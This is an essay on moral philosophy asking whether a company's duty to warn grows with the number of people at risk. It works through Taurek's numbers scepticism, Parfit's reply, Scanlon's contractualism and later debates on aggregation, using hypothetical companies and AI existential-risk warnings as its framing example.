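# Aggregating Harms to Vast Numbers of People in the Duty to Warn

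## What does the number of people at risk have to do with a duty to warn?

A duty to warn is a duty to tell people about a danger they do not know of, in time for them to act. The law mostly imposes this duty on people in particular roles. A landowner must tell guests about hazards he knows of, and health professionals have what Santa Clara University describes as a special duty to warn others when a patient poses a known threat to them. Tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for harm, imposes no such duty on ordinary bystanders, so someone who knows of a danger and keeps quiet usually owes the victim nothing. Bachar (2024) calls this a "nasty habit" and wants to reverse it.

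A company that creates a danger usually knows more about the risk than the people exposed to it, and they are exposed because of something the company did. This gives the company a moral reason to warn them, whether or not the courts in its country would hold it liable for staying silent.

The people a product endangers are usually its customers or the neighbours of a factory, but some developers of artificial intelligence now talk about danger to a much larger group. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes several alarms, including a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale mentions "existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If a company owes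 a warning to one endangered stranger, it may seem to owe something far weightier to eight billion. Whether it does, and in what sense, depends on whether numbers count, which moral philosophers have disputed since the 1970s.

### Two companies

Company A has made something that exposes one person to a 1% risk of death. Company B has made something that exposes 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive, to the same 1% risk, which comes entirely from a single event that would kill them all. Each company can eliminate the risk by issuing a warning that costs $1 billion.

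| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 8 billion |
| Risk of death for each | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths without a warning | 0.01 | 80 million |
| Cost of the warning | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost per expected death averted | $100 billion | $12.50 |

Expected deaths are the possible deaths multiplied by their probability, which gives 0.01 for A (1% of 1) and 80 million for B (1% of 8 billion). Dividing $1 billion by each figure gives the bottom row. The price is the same for both companies so that they differ only in the number of people at risk, even though $1 billion is an absurd price for warning one person.

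The 80 million is an average over two possible outcomes. If B stays silent, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that 8 billion people do. Each person B endangers has the same 1% chance of dying as the person A endangers (leaving aside that B's victims would die along with everyone they love). Anyone who thinks that A may keep quiet but B may not therefore needs a reason other than the risk to each person.

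The example of Companies A and B assumes that everyone hears the warning, everyone can act on it, and nobody is worse off for having heard it. Real warnings sometimes fall short of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* includes a case called Hazardous Waste, in which city officials have to dig up toxic material near people's homes. Anyone who stays indoors is safe, so the officials send leaflets to every household, make broadcasts and put up barriers. One resident, Curious, had no interest in toxic waste until she heard the warnings. She climbs over a barrier to look and takes in a dangerous dose. In a variant of the case, the officials know that a public warning will lead to more lung damage than doing the work in secret. The philosopher Rahul Kumar still thinks they must warn, partly because people have reason not to want officials to hide important information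 from them on the ground that they cannot handle it. If he is right, a warning can be worth having even when it saves no lives, and a price per death averted does not include that value.

### Claims, and adding them up

A *claim* (or complaint) is one person's moral demand to be spared a harm, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. *Aggregation* means adding up the harms or claims of different people, so that the total can outweigh someone else's harm or claim. Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce overall, so they aggregate harms, and for them B's silence is 8 billion times as bad as A's.

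T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the best-known attempt to do without adding up harms to different people. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. People may object only on their own behalf, so objections are compared one person at a time. Suppose that a principle puts some burden on Ann, while every alternative would put a heavier one on Ben. Ann could not then reasonably reject the principle.

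This way of thinking makes the two companies much harder to distinguish. One person can complain to A about a 1% chance of death. Eight billion people can make the same complaint to B, but none of them can add the others' danger to her own, because their deaths would not happen to her.

### What "stronger" can mean

People who say that B has the stronger duty may mean any of three things.

They may mean that it outweighs more opposing considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* equates a duty's strength with its tendency to make an act required despite considerations against it. B's duty would be stronger than A's in this sense if it outweighed, say, a confidentiality agreement that A would have to honour.

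Or they may mean that B has to give up more of its own money to warn. That is a separate question from whether the duty to warn outweighs B's other duties. Imagine a woman who can save a stranger only by losing both her legs. Few people think she has to. If she decides to do it anyway, she may surely break a promise to meet a friend for lunch, although she would otherwise have had to keep that promise even at some inconvenience. The rescue takes precedence over the promise, even though the promise demanded some sacrifice of her and the rescue was optional. *Supererogation and Duty* (Kamm and Heyd 2023) discusses this relation between precedence and personal sacrifice (supererogation means doing more than duty requires). In the same way, B's duty to warn might override every contract B has signed without obliging B to bankrupt itself.

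The remaining possibility is that B does something worse by keeping quiet. Murder is a graver wrong than breaking a promise, and it calls for more guilt, blame and punishment. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka (2019) asks how to measure the gravity of a wrong. In one of his cases, a man ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six, because he doesn't want to miss the start of a television show. If gravity depends only on the strength of the duty he broke, he has done as badly as if he had saved nobody. Hurka finds that unacceptable. For failures to do enough good, he prefers to measure the gap between what the person did and what he should have done, which here is four lives. He would also subtract whatever good the person was free to forgo for his own sake, though he thinks such subtractions should count for less when someone breaches a duty such as the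 duty not to kill. A company that keeps quiet about a danger it created is hard to classify. Its silence is a failure to protect people, which suggests measuring the gap, but it is also part of how the company kills them if the danger materialises.

All three are matters of degree. Two duties differ in degree when they have the same basis and follow the same rules, but one has more weight. B's duty would differ *in kind* from A's if it had another basis, for instance if B owed the warning to humanity as such and not only to each person in it, or if no burden could excuse B's silence while some burden could excuse A's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of a similar absolute limit that protects the person who bears the burden, which is that nobody is ever required to accept being tortured to death, however many lives it would save.

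The reason to warn can therefore be both "overwhelming" and "the same in kind" as when fewer people are at risk. Eighty million expected deaths might outweigh any reason a company could give against warning, by the same addition that makes two deaths worse than one.

### One warning serves everyone

Philosophers have mostly argued about numbers with examples of scarcity. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person or five others, and he limited his question to what he called "trade-off situations". These are *conflict cases*, choices in which helping some people means leaving others to suffer harm. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, likewise define numbers scepticism, the view now associated with Taurek, as doubt about the moral force of mere numbers "in conflict cases". Taurek set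 aside the option of helping nobody, without arguing for or against it.

Unlike medicine, a public announcement is not used up when someone receives it, so B does not have to choose which of the 8 billion people to warn. Suppose B recognised a duty to only one of them, a particular woman in Lima, and could reach her only by a public announcement. Warning her would also warn everyone else. A numbers sceptic therefore has no special reason to excuse B's silence. He can deny that five people have a better claim to the medicine than one, and still hold that each person B endangers has a claim to be told.

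Some warnings can't reach everyone at risk. A company that has only an hour to telephone people one at a time, or that can translate its notice into only two of the twenty languages they speak, must choose whom to warn. But when a single announcement does reach everyone, a conflict can arise only from the burdens the announcement imposes, and it then matters who bears them.

### Who pays for the warning

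If a warning burdens nobody, the number of people at risk makes very little difference to whether a company must give it. A single person's claim is enough when nothing counts against it, so A and B must both warn. Pummer's *Saving the Many or the Few* introduces the numbers debate with a lifebuoy that you can effortlessly throw either to three drowning strangers or to one. He treats it as open to doubt whether you must save the three, but not whether you may do nothing. A warning that burdens nobody is like a lifebuoy that can save all four. Some libertarians deny that anyone has a duty to benefit others, even when doing so requires no sacrifice. They would have to derive a duty to warn from the company's part in creating the danger, and that reasoning also works as well for one victim as for billions. Numbers might still affect how serious a wrong each company commits by staying silent.

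When the company itself bears the loss, the victims' claims must be weighed against an *agent-relative permission*, though still not against one another. This permission lets people give more weight to their own losses, or those of people close to them, than to a stranger's. Most people think that a woman may save her own life even if she could save two strangers instead. Samuel Scheffler, who gave an influential defence of such permissions, suggested that people might count their own good at up to, say, ten times its impartial weight. If claims add up, a limit like this makes numbers matter, because a loss too large to require for one person's sake may be well within what can be required for the sake of 8 billion.

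If harms to different people are not added together, it is less clear that numbers change anything. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that it would be wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we could do so by "a slight or even moderate sacrifice". This wording refers to "someone" and does not require a larger sacrifice when more people could be saved. Losing a billion dollars might be a moderate sacrifice for one of the largest technology companies but put a smaller one out of business. Read literally, the principle therefore makes a company's duty depend on its size but not on the number of people at risk.

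The numbers debate applies in full only when a warning would harm third parties, for example by setting off a panic in which people are crushed or by frightening patients away from a medicine they need. The company then has to decide between the people whom silence would harm and the people whom speaking would harm. It cannot invoke its own permission here, because the losses are not its own. A heavy loss to the company may make warning optional, and admirable if the company goes ahead, but a heavy loss to an unwilling stranger may make warning wrong. A warning may also burden more people than it protects. A's announcement, for example, might protect one person while slightly inconveniencing billions.

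Because B endangers everyone, a warning about B also protects the people it harms. A man who loses his job over the announcement avoids a 1% chance of death, and he may well think the warning was worth it. Someone who would die in the panic has no such reason to agree.

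## Why did Taurek deny that numbers count, and how did Parfit reply?

Taurek discusses a case devised by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the owner of a life-saving drug can save either one person or five. The one, whom Taurek calls David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Foot thought that we feel bound to save the five. Most people agree with her, as long as nothing else sets the six apart (for example, David isn't about to negotiate a lasting peace, and the owner hasn't promised him the drug). They usually explain that five deaths are worse than one, and that someone who can prevent only one of two bad things ought to prevent the worse.

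Taurek rejected both the verdict and the explanation. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered him a year later, argument by argument.

### Saving a friend

Suppose that the owner of the drug knows and likes David and has never met the other five. Taurek thinks she may give David the drug. He expects many readers to agree, including some who would tell her to save the five if all six were strangers. He argues that they can't have it both ways:

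1. The owner may save David, whom she likes, and let the five die.
2. A duty strong enough to make an impartial person save five lives would not lapse merely because the owner preferred someone else.
3. So there is no such duty, even when all six are strangers to her.

Taurek supports the second step by comparing the case with other duties. If the five had signed a contract for the drug, the owner's fondness for David would not release her from it. An army doctor with the last of the army's supply could not pass over five of its soldiers to treat a foreign friend. Taurek imagines the owner telling the five that she would have had to save them if she didn't happen to prefer David, and he thinks a duty that a preference can override so easily is not much of a duty.

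Parfit replies that whether she may save David depends on what he means to her. If he is only an acquaintance, she may not save him, and the first step is false. If she loves him, she may save him, but then the second step is false, because losing him would be a terrible loss to her, not just a thwarted preference, and people need not accept such losses to rescue strangers. The contract and the soldiers don't show otherwise, since a promise or a military duty can require sacrifices that an ordinary duty to help strangers would not. The argument looks stronger than it is because "someone I know and like" can describe either a colleague or a husband.

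### David's own drug

Now let the drug belong to David. If somebody tells him that it would be worse for five people to die than for him to die, he may well ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but not for him. Taurek thinks that David may keep his drug and that he wrongs nobody by doing so. If the five attacked him and took it, they would be murderers. Most people accept this much, but Taurek then extends David's permission to everyone else:

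1. David may use his drug to save himself and let the five die.
2. Whatever David may do for his own sake, another person may do for David's sake, unless she has a special obligation to the five.
3. So a stranger who owns the drug may also give it to David.

Parfit accepts the first step but rejects the second, because David's permission is agent-relative. It doesn't apply to a stranger who gives him the drug, since she would not be saving her own life. Taurek never discusses agent-relative permissions. He asks only why one person should not take the same interest in another's welfare as that other person does.

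The second step also has an alarming consequence. Most of us think that a man may keep his arm even if he could save a stranger's life by losing it. If anyone else may take his side, then a bystander who loses nothing either way may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this. He adds that a bystander may not prevent the smaller loss if the difference between the two is too great, but he thinks that the man would then have to accept the smaller loss himself. It is much more obvious that a bystander should save the life than that David's permission passes to everyone else, so Parfit's position seems stronger here.

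Parfit's reply does not imply that every rescue is a duty. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, who took Taurek's side, suggested that if a rescuer could blamelessly have refused to make a heroic sacrifice, nobody can criticise her for saving one person instead of five. In *Correspondence*, Parfit imagined a rescuer who could save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella, with either rescue requiring a heroic sacrifice. She may do neither, but she would be at fault if she saved the umbrella instead of Fried's life. By the same reasoning, a company that could blamelessly refuse to pay for a warning might still do wrong if it paid for one that reached five people when the same money would have reached five million.

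### Does anyone suffer the total?

Taurek also has an argument that doesn't depend on anybody's permissions. Suppose that all six are strangers to the owner, who will be no better or worse off whoever lives. If she must save the five, he says, it must be because their deaths would be the worse outcome. But an outcome is worse *for* someone, or relative to some purpose, and he can't see what it would mean for it to be simply worse. Each of the five stands to lose his life, and the deaths of the other four don't add to his loss. David stands to lose just as much, so by saving the five the owner spares nobody a greater loss than the one she lets David suffer.

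Taurek contrasts people with objects in a fire. If the owner values six objects equally and can carry out either five of them or the other one, she should take the five, because together they are worth five times as much to her. Damage to Michelangelo's *Pietà* matters because people value the statue, whereas the loss of a man's arm matters to Taurek because the man will miss it. He thinks about pain in the same way, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

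Parfit points out that nobody thinks many people's small pains add up to someone feeling a large one. People who add up suffering believe that many small pains can together be *as bad as* a large one. A man might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for him than one migraine, because he would suffer more in all. If fifty people instead have one such headache each, and each headache is about as bad as before, there is about as much suffering as when one man had all fifty. Taurek accepts that there can be more suffering within one life, and he freely compares the pains of different people, so Parfit sees no reason why he should find a total across people hard to understand.

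Taurek might instead mean that there is more suffering when more people suffer, but that this makes things no worse morally. Parfit knew of only one other person who held such a view, C. S. Lewis, who wrote that a million fellow-sufferers add no more pain. The view is unusual, but that doesn't refute it. The comparison with a single life also helps less when the harm is death, because a man can have fifty headaches but can't die five times. Parfit could count lost years of life instead. Even then, the man with fifty headaches has his own reason to avoid all fifty, whereas each of fifty people has such a reason to avoid only one.

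Taurek also argues that if the deaths of the five were the worse outcome, David would be morally deficient in preferring it, and that he plainly isn't. Parfit answers that a person may prefer the worse of two outcomes when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him. Parfit also allows that we might help one person in agony before any number of people with slight pains. We could say that the person in agony has the more urgent claim and still believe that it is worse when more people suffer.

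### The coin and the evacuation ship

With no reason to prefer either side, Taurek would toss a coin, giving each of the six a 50% chance of living. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other. Lang and Lawlor find that he argues for something weaker than a rule of equal chances for everyone, though many readers think he requires the coin toss. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads him as holding that the toss best expresses equal concern, but that the owner may also save the five or save David without tossing.

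Parfit sees some merit in tossing a coin. When the choice is between saving one stranger's life and saving another's, a toss gives both a chance and has no drawback. When the choice is between one stranger's life and another's arm, a toss would also give the second man a chance, but if he won, the first would die, and Parfit thinks that this outweighs the gain in fairness. He says the same about the choice between David and the five.

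Taurek knew that his view would sound absurd coming from an official. He imagines a volcano erupting on an island, with a crowd waiting at the north end and a few people in the south. The captain of the only Coast Guard ship tosses a coin and heads south. Taurek concedes that the captain may well have a duty to go north, but he derives that duty from an agreement among the islanders, who own the ship together. If none of them knows in advance where he will be during an eruption, a policy of saving the larger group gives each of them the best chance of rescue. Everyone can accept that policy for his own sake, without agreeing that his life is worth less than the lives of several others.

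The justification fails if people already know which group they will be in. Islanders who live in the south would pay an equal share for a ship that always went north first. They could fairly insist on a smaller contribution or another policy, such as a coin toss. Parfit agrees that they would have a complaint, but thinks the northerners should meet it by paying the southerners' share. Otherwise, a man who had helped pay for the ship could demand a coin toss to decide whether it saved five people or his umbrella.

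An emergency service that has time to translate an alert into only two of twenty languages is in much the same position as the captain. People who did not know which language they would speak would choose the two with the most speakers. But everyone does know which language they speak, and speakers of the smallest language can see that this policy will never favor them, so Taurek's concession would not justify it to them.

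Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, tries to explain why numbers seem to matter in public policy without appealing to a duty to save the most people. She builds on a 1967 note by Elizabeth Anscombe, who doubted, ten years before Taurek, that Foot's doctor had to save the five. Munoz-Dardé distinguishes reasons that make a choice *intelligible* from *conclusive* reasons, which make it wrong to choose anything else. She rejects Taurek's claim that numbers should not count for any of us, because the fact that five is more than one makes it intelligible to save the five. But she doesn't think this fact is a conclusive reason to save them.

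She agrees that it looks fanatical to say that a government may choose either when the choice is between saving one child and saving a billion people. She explains this by saying that there is a limit to what anyone can reasonably claim from a common stock. She describes a disease that kills one person in a hundred million in their mid-teens, and a cure that would take all the money now going to education, the arts and the humanities. A teenager with the disease has as grave a need as anyone could have, but he can't reasonably claim all that money. In the same way, the single child can't claim everything that would save the billion.

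This idea is ingenious, but it is hard to explain why the whole budget is too much to spend on one child without mentioning how many other people need it. Applied to Companies A and B, the idea gives a clear result. One person would be asking A to spend $1 billion on him alone, while each of the 8 billion people would be asking B to spend 12.5 cents. But we get the 12.5 cents by dividing the bill by the number of people, which is a way of counting them.

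Munoz-Dardé explains smaller emergencies differently. A landslide has trapped one person in one cave and a hundred in another, and rescuers have time to reach only one cave. She suggests that they head for the hundred because rescues often go wrong and they are more likely to save at least one person there. If the caves held forty-one and sixty people, the rescuers might think harder about which was easier to reach. She may be right about forty-one and sixty, but if both rescues in the first case were certain to succeed, most people would presumably still choose the hundred, and her explanation would no longer apply.

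### Does equality favour the larger group?

Taurek and Parfit both appeal to equality. Taurek compared a policy of saving the larger group to rescuing people in order of IQ. Parfit ends his article with the words "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," in answer to the charge that such a policy fails to show equal concern for each person.

Muñoz argues that equality supports neither side. He draws on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose that a rescuer can save either Al alone or both Bob and Cait, and that each of the three votes to live. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait win. This rule treats the voters as equals because it is *anonymous*, meaning that the result depends on how many people voted each way, not on who they were. Under unanimity rule, one option beats another only if every voter prefers it, so Al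 can stop Bob and Cait from winning, and they can stop him. This rule is anonymous too, since everyone has the same veto. Taurek's position resembles unanimity rule because it implies that rescuing the larger group is not a duty as long as one person would lose by it.

To get from equality to Parfit's conclusion, we need a further principle, *responsiveness*, which says that one extra vote breaks a tie. Majority rule is responsive, but unanimity rule and two-thirds majority rule aren't, and a two-thirds rule doesn't seem to treat anyone as an inferior. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that a theory fails to take a person into account if her presence cannot break a tie. Muñoz replies that this is a claim about how each person should count, and that people who agree that everyone counts equally can still disagree about how.

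He makes a similar point about an argument by Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman. In their example, a commander can send armour to an outpost with five soldiers or to an outpost with one, and any soldier without armour will die. They think the commander should send it to the five, because that comes closest to giving everyone an equal share. One common measure of inequality adds up the differences between every pair of people. There are five unequal pairs whichever outpost gets the armour and none if the commander keeps it in the warehouse, so equality on its own can't rule out helping nobody.

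Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but he suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count. Parfit's replies fit that suspicion. They seriously weaken the arguments about friends and about David's own drug, but Parfit can say little to someone who understands the total and doesn't think it matters, except that this sounds strange.

### Sparing one more person when nobody loses

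Could someone who holds Taurek's view object if the owner gave one person a fifth of the drug and poured the rest away? Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that he could. Suppose that Aaron and Alex need half of the drug each, while Betty needs all of it. A 1 stands for survival and a 0 for death:

| | Aaron | Alex | Betty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Aaron and Alex | 1 | 1 | 0 |
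| Save Aaron only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Save Betty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saving Aaron and Alex is better for Alex than saving only Aaron, and it is worse for nobody. The *Pareto principle* is that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Taurek's article doesn't mention the principle, though Kamm reports that he accepted it in conversation. Muñoz thinks it follows from Taurek's concern for individuals. Anyone who cares about Alex will want her to live, and nobody here has an opposing interest, so we can prefer saving both without adding her life to Aaron's.

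Together with Taurek's view, the Pareto principle conflicts with the claim that "at least as good as" is *transitive* (so that whenever X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, X is also at least as good as Z). On Taurek's view, saving only Aaron is neither better nor worse than saving Betty, and saving Betty is neither better nor worse than saving Aaron and Alex. If transitivity held, saving only Aaron would be at least as good as saving Aaron and Alex, but under the Pareto principle it is worse.

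Some of Taurek's defenders, including Weyma Lübbe, hope to avoid this problem by saying that saving only Aaron is worse than saving Betty because it wastes half a dose that Alex needed. Muñoz applies this to a larger case, in which a hundred people need 1% of the drug each and Betty needs all of it. Saving ninety-nine and wasting the last 1% would then be worse than saving Betty, even though two people would die instead of a hundred. Lübbe's solution also fails if every option wastes some of the drug.

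Muñoz concludes that Taurek must give up transitivity, and that he can reasonably do so. The table illustrates this by giving each outcome a separate score for each person. One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher in some column and lower in none. Ordinary choices sometimes work like this. I may think neither coffee nor tea is the better drink and prefer my coffee slightly hotter, yet still not rank the hotter coffee above the tea.

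Taurek's view is also extreme because no improvement is ever large enough to settle the choice. If the coffee kept improving, it would eventually be better than the tea, but for Taurek, saving a hundred people is never better than saving Betty. Muñoz sketches a milder version, "Taurek Lite", in which numbers begin to count once the difference between the groups is big enough. Someone who held it could toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving two, and still save 8 billion people over one.

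### A warning that costs nobody anything

Suppose now that Companies A and B could issue their warnings for free, and nobody would panic, lose a job or suffer in any other way. For B, the table would have 8 billion columns. Every person has a better chance of living if B issues its warning, so the Pareto principle favours that warning without any adding up, and it also favours A's warning because of a single column.

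Taurek's view therefore gives B no excuse for silence. Everyone has a reason to want the warning, and nobody is in David's position, with a reason to oppose it. Tossing a coin would be pointless, because it would give people only a 50% chance of hearing a warning that they could all hear for certain.

The Pareto principle shows only that it would be better to give the warning, and Taurek left open whether it is wrong to help nobody. Muñoz reads him as accepting a duty to save someone when doing so requires little sacrifice from the rescuer. Anscombe, whom Munoz-Dardé quotes, defends such a duty, arguing that if the doctor leaves the drug on the shelf, all the patients can reproach him, because it was there to meet a need and he let it go to waste. She doesn't think that any one patient can say "You owed it to me", since they could then all say it, and there isn't enough of the drug for them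 all. But a public warning is enough for everyone, so each of the 8 billion could say "You owed it to me" to B.

Parfit's view also requires both companies to warn people, but he and Taurek disagree about how bad it would be if they didn't. By Parfit's reasoning, the 80 million expected deaths make B's silence far worse than A's. Taurek must deny that the larger number of people at risk makes B's silence worse, because no single person faces 80 million deaths.

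The Pareto principle may let him say something close to what Parfit says. If the person A endangers is also one of B's 8 billion, she is in equal danger whichever company keeps quiet, while everyone else is in danger only from B. B's silence is then worse for billions of people and better for nobody, so Taurek could agree that it has the worse result. But suppose that she lives on a space station, out of B's reach. B's silence is now better for her than A's would be, and Taurek can no longer rank the two, although B still endangers 8 billion people and A still endangers one. (Whether B commits more *wrongs* than A is a separate question.)

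Taurek's view would be much harder to accept if the warning did hurt someone. If B's announcement were certain to start a stampede that killed one man, he would be in David's position, and Taurek's reasoning seems to let B keep quiet for his sake, whatever the danger to everyone else. Taurek does limit his conclusions to people without special obligations, and B arguably has such an obligation to everybody it has put in danger, but that includes the man in the crowd.

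## Can a theory that compares people one at a time favour the many?

Taurek compared the six patients' losses one at a time, found that nobody stood to lose more than David, and concluded that the owner of the drug may save David. Scanlon also compares people one at a time, but he thinks she must save the five. If he can consistently hold both views, the people Company B endangers might have a better case than the person Company A endangers, without anyone adding up their deaths.

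### How contractualism tests a principle

Contractualism tests principles, not single acts. A *principle* here is a general claim about which reasons are good enough for acting in a certain way, such as "a company may keep quiet about a danger when a warning would be expensive". To compare two principles, we can:

1. list the objections that each person could make, on her own behalf, to living under each principle;
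2. set the objections to one principle against the objections to the other, one person against one person;
3. reject the principle that faces the strongest single objection.

An act is wrong if this procedure leaves no principle that permits it. Scanlon leaves the weighing of objections to judgment and doesn't measure them only by how much people would suffer. Someone may also object that a principle treats her unfairly, and his case for saving the five depends on this kind of objection.

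The *individualist restriction* allows only single persons' reasons, never sums of them, to count for or against a principle. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that under this restriction one person can't object that a principle would kill a hundred people, because a hundred deaths wouldn't happen to that person, and a hundred people can't combine their separate objections into a larger one.

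We may still add up what happens within one life. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, borrows Parfit's example of acts of pollution that each shorten other people's lives by less than a minute. One such act is trivial, but one person may breathe in the effects of a great many. In the same way, a woman considering a principle that lets companies keep quiet about 1% risks of death can object to every silent company she would encounter. If there were fifty of them and the risks were independent, she would have about a 40% chance of dying from one. Scanlon adds that people have reason to want *assurance* that others won't harm them, as well as not to be harmed. The one person whom Company A endangers can make both objections without mentioning anybody else, though A can also object to the accumulated cost of the warnings a principle would require it to give.

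Scanlon's best-known example is Transmitter Room. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injuries won't get worse if they wait.

Jones can object to a principle that lets the rescuers wait, because it would leave him in agony for an hour. Each viewer can object to a principle that requires the rescuers to free him now, because she would miss fifteen minutes of football. His objection is far stronger than hers, so the rescuers must free him. For Scanlon, the size of the audience makes no difference, because even if a billion viewers miss about 28,000 years of football between them, none of them misses more than fifteen minutes.

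Most people welcome this result. But the same procedure seems to support Taurek when everyone stands to lose the same. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, uses a small version of Taurek's case: Alan needs all the medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. Alan objects to a principle that would let him die. Bob and Christine each have an equally strong objection to one that would let them die, so the comparison ends in a tie.

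### How Kamm and Scanlon try to break the tie

Frances Kamm, who isn't a contractualist but shares Scanlon's suspicion of adding up, offered two arguments for saving Bob and Christine. Her aggregation argument is about which outcome is worse:

1. It is worse if Bob and Christine both die than if only Bob dies, because it is worse for Christine and better for nobody.
2. From an impartial point of view, Alan's death would be exactly as bad as Bob's.
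3. So we can put Alan in Bob's place in the first step, and it is worse if Bob and Christine die than if only Alan dies.

This argument doesn't require adding two deaths together. In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, Chapman finds similar proofs in work by Gregory Kavka, Iwao Hirose and Michael Otsuka. Taurek could reject the argument by denying that outcomes can be simply worse. He could also follow Muñoz and say that neither Alan's death nor Bob's is worse than the other, but that they aren't exactly equal either, in which case we can't swap them.

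Even if the argument succeeds, Kamm doesn't think it settles what to do, because we may be able to produce the better outcome only by treating someone unfairly. Contractualists have a further problem with the argument, because it appeals to the badness of an outcome, which is not any one person's objection.

Kamm's balancing argument is meant to show that saving the larger group is fair:

1. Set Alan's claim against Bob's. They are equally strong, so they balance.
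2. Christine's claim remains, and nobody on Alan's side is left to balance it.
3. So her claim decides the matter, and we should save her and Bob.

According to Kamm, Alan has no complaint, because his claim has counted fully against an equal one.

Scanlon turned this into an objection that an individual could make. If only Alan and Bob needed the medicine, the owner could save either. Each man's presence makes a difference, because without him she would have to save the other. Suppose Christine then joins Bob, and some principle still lets the owner choose as before. Christine can complain that the owner is choosing as if Christine weren't there. Scanlon argues that if her life has the same significance as the others, it must be able to break the tie. Bob could make the same complaint if he were the one who arrived later.

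Christine objects to how the principle treats her, which the individualist restriction allows. She does not claim that two deaths are worse than one.

### Is this adding up after all?

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that Scanlon's argument for favouring the many does combine claims. Alan's claim ties with Bob's and with Christine's when each pair is compared separately. Christine's claim tips the balance only when it is combined with Bob's, just as adding a kilogram to one side of a pair of scales with a kilogram on each side lowers that side only because two kilograms are heavier than one. Otsuka returned to the problem in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* (2006). Thom Brooks observes that if Otsuka is right, Scanlon no longer has the clear alternative to utilitarianism that he wanted.

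Rahul Kumar and Jussi Suikkanen have defended versions of the reply that Alan's and Bob's claims cancel out, which leaves only Christine's and nothing to combine it with. Doggett finds this very odd. When only Alan and Bob are in danger, their claims plainly don't cancel out, because if they did, the owner would be free to save neither. Bob's claim would therefore have to disappear once Christine is in danger too, and it is hard to see how the chance to save her as well could remove the reason to save him.

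A better reply distinguishes the reasons for adopting a rule from what the rule requires. Zhang argues that the individualist restriction applies only to the reasons. An individual might have good reasons, on her own behalf, to want a rule that requires rescuers to count the people they can save. Otsuka may be right that a rescuer who follows Scanlon's rule combines claims, but Scanlon can reply that the case for the rule rests on Christine's complaint alone.

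This reply works only if Christine has a complaint, and Doggett denies that Taurek's view ignores her. On that view, the owner may save Christine, and must save her if the owner saves Bob, so her presence affects what the owner must do. Suppose Alan is on one island, Bob and Christine are on another, and we must save the larger group. If Diane then washes up beside Bob and Christine, she doesn't change where the boat should go, but she does change whom the crew must take aboard. Doggett thinks that if this is enough to take Diane into account, it should be enough for Christine too.

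But the two women are not in quite the same position. If Alan had two companions, Diane's arrival would turn a duty to go to his island into a free choice between the islands. On Taurek's view, once each island has someone on it, no new arrival ever changes where the boat may go. Scanlon could say that fairness requires each person to be able to change this, but he would be assuming what Muñoz calls responsiveness, which equality alone doesn't establish.

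Scanlon's argument also leaves room for a weighted lottery, which Jens Timmermann defends. If Alan had a one-third chance of rescue and the other two had a two-thirds chance, Christine's presence would make a difference. Scanlon replies that if her presence is a reason to save her group, the owner should act on it without drawing lots. His reply is plausible, but the complaint that she might as well not be there doesn't establish it, because the lottery answers that complaint too.

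Doggett uses a case called Finger to test the idea that reasons combine. Fred and George are dying, and Helga is about to lose a finger. A rescuer can save either Fred's life or George's life and Helga's finger. If the reasons to help George and Helga add up, the rescuer has to help them. Doggett thinks the rescuer may save Fred instead, and Kamm agrees, because she doesn't think so small a benefit should decide who lives. But Helga can make a complaint much like Christine's. Somebody will die whatever the rescuer does, but Helga will lose her finger only if the rescuer saves Fred. Unless Kamm can explain how large a loss must be to break a tie, Doggett suspects that people call a loss large enough only when they already think it should break the tie.

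Scanlon later wrote of his book, "I was under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation."

### Giving equal consideration

Zhang tries to solve it by starting from another complaint. Suppose that the owner saves Alan. She has treated his life as important enough to justify letting two other people die. Bob's life matters just as much, so it must be important enough to justify that too. But she could save Bob, along with Christine, by letting only Alan die, so she has a stronger reason to do that than to save Alan. Bob can ask why she would let two people die for Alan but not one for him.

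This argument has an advantage over the tie-breaker when the groups are very unequal in size. On Scanlon's account, Bob's complaint is the same whether he is one of two people or one of a billion. On Zhang's account, the complaint gets stronger as the group grows, because the owner gives up more and more lives for Alan while still refusing to give up one for Bob. Zhang also extends the idea to unequal claims, so that what we would give up for each of two people should be roughly proportional to the strength of that person's claim.

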